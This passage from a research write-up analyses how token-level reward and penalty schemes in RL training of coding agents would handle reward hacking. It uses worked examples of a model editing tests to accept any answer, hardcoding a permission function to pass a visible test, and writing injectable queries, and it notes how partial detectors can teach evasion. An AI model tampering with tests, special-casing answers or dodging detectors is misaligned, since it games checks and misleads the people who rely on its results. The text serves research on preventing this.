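| Action-Trace Credit | Execution in a browser, judge, record of function calls | Extra credit, or a lighter penalty, for functions that worked | No |
| Diagnostic weights (Jin and colleagues) | Judge with a list of requirements, analysis of related code | Heavier penalty on code blamed for a failure | No |
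| SRCode | Teacher model that marks secure code and finds vulnerabilities | Praise for secure tokens, but not the penalty | Security only |
| A3 | Execution, shell parser | Reward or penalty on whole commands | No |
| DRACO | Judge that writes criteria and cites steps | Reward or penalty on cited steps | No |
| FAULT | Self-diagnosis, teacher model at the start, task outcomes | Penalty on steps with diagnosed errors | No |

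## Would these methods blame the right code? Three worked cases

No published experiment appears to have compared a localized penalty with a whole-attempt penalty for test tampering, special-casing or insecure code. But the methods' published formulas can be applied to small invented examples to show which tokens each method would reward or penalize. These calculations give the direction and size of a single update, but they can't predict how a model would behave after hundreds of updates.

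### Test tampering

Suppose four attempts at the permission task start with the same search. Two then edit the test so it accepts any answer, and earn a reward of 1. The other two edit the program but fail to repair it, and earn 0. A3, Su and Wen's method, groups similar shell commands and compares the returns of the attempts that ran them. Its turn residual compares attempts within a group, while its tree margin compares one group's average with the average of all attempts that reached the same point.

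The table shows both terms for the turn with the edit, before A3 scales and combines them. It counts only single commands. Whenever the detector detects tampering, it changes the return from 1 to −1.

| Tampering caught | Test and program edits grouped | Turn residual, tampering | Tree margin, tampering | Turn residual, honest | Tree margin, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | apart | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
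| None | together | +0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Both | apart | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Both | together | −0.67 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 |
| One of two | apart | +2 uncaught, −2 caught | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two | together | +1.33 uncaught, −1.33 caught | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However A3 groups the commands, it reinforces tampering without a detector and discourages it with a perfect one. The grouping affects which term contains the signal, but the returns alone determine the signal's sign.

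When the detector catches one of the two tampering attempts, tampering and honest work have the same average return, so the tree margin is zero. Training pushes the model towards the uncaught attempt and away from the caught one, and these pushes cancel on everything the two attempts share. The remaining push is towards whatever distinguished the uncaught attempt. If that difference is why the detector missed the attempt, the model learns to evade detection, as Jiang and colleagues observed with a detector that relied on the wording of the code.

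If the detector catches a share c of tampering, the average return of tampering is 1 − 2c. An honest failure returns 0, so tampering has the higher average return whenever the detector catches less than half of it. A whole-attempt penalty of the same size has the same threshold. Grouping commands by syntax therefore doesn't let a trainer use a weaker detector.

It also places the penalty imprecisely. Suppose the detector catches both cheats and A3 groups the edits apart. All four attempts began with the same search, so they form one group at that turn. In each tampering attempt, the search gets a turn residual of −0.67, plus a discounted part of the tree margin from the next turn. The tampering edit gets only the −0.5 margin, so before scaling, the harmless search can receive more blame than the tampering. The honest attempts push the same search equally in the other direction, so the blame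 cancels on average but adds noise.

In this case, only the tree margin distinguishes the two kinds of edit, and it contributes the least of the three terms. In Su and Wen's final training run, it supplied 21.5% of the combined signal, compared with 30.8% for the turn residual and 47.7% for the episode term, which is the same for every turn.

Whether A3 would group the edits apart depends on how it simplifies commands. Consider these two:

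```bash
sed -i 's/is False/is not None/' tests/test_auth.py
sed -i 's/return True/return user.is_admin/' src/auth.py
```

The first command weakens a test and the second changes the program. Each consists of a command name, an option, a replacement rule and a path. If A3 reduces both rules and both paths to placeholders, the distance between the commands is 0. If it keeps their full text, two of the four parts differ and the distance is 0.5. Su and Wen write that the distance compares structural form "rather than surface paths or literal values", which suggests the two commands would look alike. Neither their definition of the signature nor their algorithm includes a rule that keeps test folders distinct.

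The clustering method makes a merger more likely. A3 uses single linkage, which joins two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. A command that edits both a test and a source file could link the groups.

Other bypasses are easier to separate. Deleting a test uses a different command from editing a program. Adding `--no-verify` to `git commit -m "fix"` adds a fifth part to a four-part command, so the two versions are 0.2 apart. The grouping threshold determines whether that is enough to separate them.

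When a loophole is in the environment, preventing the exploit is simpler than marking it in the signature. To add a marker whenever a command writes to a protected test file, a trainer needs a program that recognises such commands, and the trainer could use the same program to reject the edit or restore the file before grading. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training Xiaomi's MiMo models, describes an agent whose task was to find leaks and weaknesses in the training environments. The developers repeated the process until the agent could find no successful exploit in any of them.

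### Special-casing

The permission function from the first examples runs `return False` if alice tries to delete something and `return True` in every other case.

Wang and colleagues designed Action-Trace Credit for web pages, where it gives extra credit to functions that ran during a successful action. A trainer could apply the same rule to a test suite by treating a passed test as a successful action. The function would then get extra credit, because it ran during a test that passed.

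Suppose the attempt has 1,000 tokens, 30 of them in this function, and this is the only function in the trace. With an advantage of +1, the function's tokens get +1.48 each and all others get +0.985. With an advantage of −1, perhaps because a detector has lowered the reward, the function's tokens get −0.51 and the others get −1.015. Action-Trace Credit thus reinforces the cheat more than the rest of the attempt when the cheat succeeds, and penalizes it less when the attempt scores badly. It would take almost three penalties to cancel one reward of equal size, compared with one penalty under a uniform advantage.

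The rule would treat a genuine permission function the same way, so it doesn't favour special-casing over a real solution that passes. It only directs more of an undeserved reward to the code that caused it.

A more detailed trace would make this worse. The browser records which functions were active, but not which lines ran. For the alice test, a line-by-line trace would include the condition and `return False`, but not `return True`. Assigning credit for this false pass by line would therefore single out the memorised answer and reinforce the cheat more precisely.

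Wang and colleagues found a reward loophole in their own training and closed it by changing the score. When a judge rewarded pages mainly for working interactions, the functionality of the model's games rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but their visual quality fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to simplify the pages in ways the judge missed. The team added a comparison with screenshots of good reference pages and subtracted points for visible deterioration, which raised visual quality to 82.3. They added Action-Trace Credit only after making this change.

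Methods that localize failures have a different problem, because special-casing produces no failure to analyse. EGCA, Kumar and colleagues' method, compares only failing programs with a reference and spreads the advantage evenly across each passing program. Only about 35% of the programs in their training data were failures of the type that EGCA compares step by step.

EGCA might still catch some special-casing through its constraints. Its reward is the share of tests passed, or zero if the program violates the constraints. If the debugging model derives a constraint that the program must look up the user's role, the alice function gets zero reward even though it passes the tests. EGCA would then detect the special-casing, but it spreads the resulting penalty over the whole program, and an unusual but legitimate solution could violate the same constraint.

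Now suppose the trainer adds a second test, unseen by the model, which checks that an ordinary user named bob may not delete records either. The function returns `True`, so the test fails, and the two runs can now be compared. The condition about alice is false for bob, so the wrong value comes from the last line, `return True`. A method that follows the execution would most naturally blame that line, not the memorised branch. In a sense it would be right, since the answer for alice is correct and the real fault is that the function never checks the user's role.

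To penalise the memorised branch, a trainer needs evidence from something other than execution. One source is the shared constants that *TestJack* looks for. The words "alice" and "delete" appear in both the program and the visible test, so comparing the two files would find the exact tokens, but it would also flag legitimate code that needs the same constants.

### Insecure patterns

Localization is easiest for the joined query from the order search. Suppose the training tests include an attack with the label `x' OR 'a'='a`, and the reference solution passes the label as a separate parameter. The unsafe program fails the test, and its `query` variable contains the attacker's text while the reference's does not. EGCA's comparison should stop at the assignment to `query` and penalize the tokens that join the strings. A taint analyser such as REAL's, which follows user input to the database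 call, could find the same line without a reference solution.

*SPLASH* (2026) indicates roughly how accurate a locating detector can be without either. It compares the probabilities a language model assigns to each token of a program under two contrasting instructions, adds up the differences for each statement, and flags the statement with the highest total. In programs known to be insecure, it ranked the vulnerable statement first 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice, and among the top three 85% of the time. Its advantage over chance was smaller for whole programs. In picking a secure program from several candidates for the same task, it succeeded in 74% of the cases where the choice mattered, compared with 54% for a random choice.

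When the flaw is a missing permission check, there is no such statement to find. In the introductory example of Zhao and colleagues' paper on SusVibes, the agent omitted a call to `check_unsafe_opts` that its solution needs to pass the security tests. Every line the agent did write could also appear in a secure solution.

Wang and colleagues trace only successful actions, partly for this reason. This avoids blaming the wrong function, but it also means Action-Trace Credit never penalizes an omission more than anything else.

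EGCA could at least find the place where a check is missing. On a malicious input, the reference program would stop at its check while the agent's program continued, so the two runs would diverge there. The penalty would fall on whatever code the agent's program ran next, such as the call that runs the command. This would help only if making that code less likely also makes the check more likely.

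Suppose that, at this point, the model runs the command immediately in 90% of attempts, writes a line to a log first in 8%, and writes the check in 2%. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each option, a penalty of size 1 on running the command changes the scores in these proportions:

```text
run the command:   −0.10
write to the log:  +0.08
write the check:   +0.02
```

The log line gains four times as much as the check, although it does nothing for security. The probability that a penalty removes from an action goes mostly to whatever the model was already likely to do instead. A reward of the same size on the check would raise the check's score by 0.98 and lower the other two scores. The model writes the check in only two of 100 attempts, so over many attempts rewards and penalties would each raise its score by about the same amount, but the rewards would do so without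 encouraging the log line.

This suggests using localization differently when code is missing, by rewarding the check in the attempts that contain it. In the group with six secure and two insecure attempts, each secure attempt had an advantage of +0.58. If a secure attempt has 1,000 tokens and the check takes up 20, an even spread gives the check 2% of that advantage. Placing all of it on the check would make the signal there 50 times as strong. SRCode takes a similar approach by giving extra reward to tokens that implement security. If no attempt in the group contains the check, this approach has nothing to reinforce either.

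A trainer can then supply the missing code from outside. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar method for cheating in repair tasks. In each case, the model reflected on its faulty reasoning, revised the faulty turn and continued from there, and the developers trained on the corrected attempts. For an insecure solution, the corrected turn could include the missing check. MiMo's developers combined this data with network isolation and explicit instructions, so the data's own effect is hard to judge. SecureVibe's hint-guided training can also raise the probability of a check at the point where the model left it out.

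Many real vulnerabilities involve more than a single bad or missing line. In SusVibes, the human security repair changes an average of 29.9 lines in 1.6 files, while the complete feature takes 175 lines. Even perfect localization would therefore often have to mark about a sixth of the solution. Two independent solutions of that size will seldom be similar enough for EGCA's structural comparison, in which case EGCA would spread the penalty evenly. Kumar and colleagues also leave programs with several files to future work.

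### When localization would help

The three cases suggest that a trainer should localize penalties but not rewards. Let c be the share of unsafe attempts that a detector catches, h the share of those catches where it also finds the right tokens, and s the unsafe tokens' share of the attempt. An uncaught attempt has an advantage of A, and a caught one gets a total penalty of P. The average push on the unsafe tokens is then

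```text
penalty spread evenly:   s × (1 − c) × A  −  s × c × P
penalty localized:       s × (1 − c) × A  −  h × c × P
```

Suppose the detector catches 30% of unsafe attempts and locates the fault in 58% of those, the rate *SPLASH* achieved. Let A and P both be 1, and let 12 of 1,000 tokens be unsafe. With an evenly spread penalty, the average push on the unsafe tokens is +0.005, so training still reinforces them. With a localized penalty, it is −0.166. Undetected attempts reward the unsafe tokens only slightly because the reward is spread over the whole attempt, while each detection that locates the fault applies the full penalty to them.

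That advantage shrinks if the trainer concentrates rewards too. If an allocator places the reward of each uncaught attempt on 60 edited tokens, including the 12 unsafe ones, the rewards contribute +0.14 instead of +0.008, and the net push weakens to −0.034. In the A3 example, rewards and penalties fell on the edits with equal force, so catching half of the tampering only cancelled its average reinforcement.

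The calculation may overstate how well localization works in practice, because it assumes the detector's misses are random. If a detector recognises strings joined with a plus sign but not those built with Python's `format` method, the second kind never gets a penalty. Training would reinforce the second kind every time it passes the tests, and localization would only speed up the switch to it from the first.

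Location errors matter in the same way. When *SPLASH* picks the wrong statement, a harmless line gets the full penalty. Scattered errors do little damage to any one kind of statement, but if the detector always flags the call to `db.execute`, which the safe query also needs, the model may learn to avoid database calls. A false alarm on a secure program similarly discourages one statement strongly instead of the whole solution slightly. That is gentler overall, unless the alarms keep falling on the same kind of code.

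Localization also helps less in short attempts. If the unsafe tokens make up a fifth of a short function, a fifth of an evenly spread penalty already falls on them, and comparing attempts provides much of the remaining localization.

### An experiment to test it

A direct test would train copies of one model with the same tasks, detector and total penalty, and change only where the penalty lands. The usual way of penalizing an attempt, subtracting points from its reward, also changes the average of its group and so the advantages of all the other attempts. To avoid that, researchers could calculate the advantage A from the functional tests alone and apply the penalty afterwards. For an attempt with T tokens, F of them flagged:

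```text
whole attempt:   every token gets  A − P
localized:       flagged tokens get  A − P × T / F,   all others get  A
```

Both versions add up to the same total. Gandhi and colleagues gave their step weights the same property, leaving out tokens that belong to no step so that the total stays exact.

With an A of +0.58 and a P of 0.1, the whole-attempt version gives each token +0.48, so training still reinforces the 12 unsafe tokens. The localized version gives them −7.75 each. For an attempt of 100,000 tokens, the penalty on each unsafe token would be about 100 times as large. GRPO normally limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, and that limit could remove much of a penalty that large. Researchers would therefore have to cap the localized penalty and reduce the whole-attempt penalty to match.

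The comparison needs at least five versions:

| Version | Penalty | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests only | None | How training changes security and cheating without a detector |
| Whole attempt | P on every token | The benefit of the detector |
| Localized | The same total on flagged tokens | The benefit of placing the penalty |
| Random location | The same total on an equal number of random tokens | Whether concentration alone has an effect |
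| Localized praise | The same total as a reward on security checks in secure attempts | Whether rewarding a check works where nothing can be blamed |

Kumar and colleagues tested placing the advantage at random, which did little better than spreading it evenly. They measured only whether programs worked, and only on short problems.

The tasks should include insecure code with a faulty line, insecure code with a missing check, and environments where the agent can special-case or edit the tests. For cheating, Jiang and colleagues' whole-attempt penalty can serve as a baseline. With that penalty, 16% to 17% of attempts passed without cheating and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty. Running the detector added less than a second to training steps of about 107 seconds. For security, security tests could determine whether the code is unsafe, and a method such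 as *SPLASH* could locate the problem.

All versions must also learn from the same groups of attempts. In SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues kept a group for ordinary GRPO only if its rewards differed and at least one was positive, but their hint-guided version could also learn from groups with identical rewards. Readers could easily mistake the effect of such a difference for a benefit of token-level credit.

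Researchers would then use new tasks, with tests and detectors not used in training, to measure how often the model cheats and what share of its working solutions are secure. If they used a hidden test to lower the reward for special-casing, they would need a second set of hidden tests for the evaluation. They should also report how many tasks the model solves honestly, since a model that submits nothing would never cheat or write vulnerable code.

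It would also be worth checking where the penalties landed. Zhu and colleagues did this using a language model's labels as the reference, but when they had 48 of the attempts labelled again without showing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed to within one step in only 75% of cases. Repaired vulnerabilities are a more reliable reference, because the human repair shows which lines changed and, if a check was missing, where it belongs.

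Small gains would be hard to detect. If 30% of solutions are secure, a single evaluation on 186 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to that. Detecting a five-point gain would require several runs of each version, or many more tasks.

Such an experiment could refute the formulas' prediction that localized penalties will reduce joined queries and `verify=False` more than whole-attempt penalties do, especially in long attempts, but will make little difference to missing checks. If localized penalties reduced missing checks just as much, the benefit would have to come from something other than penalizing the right tokens.
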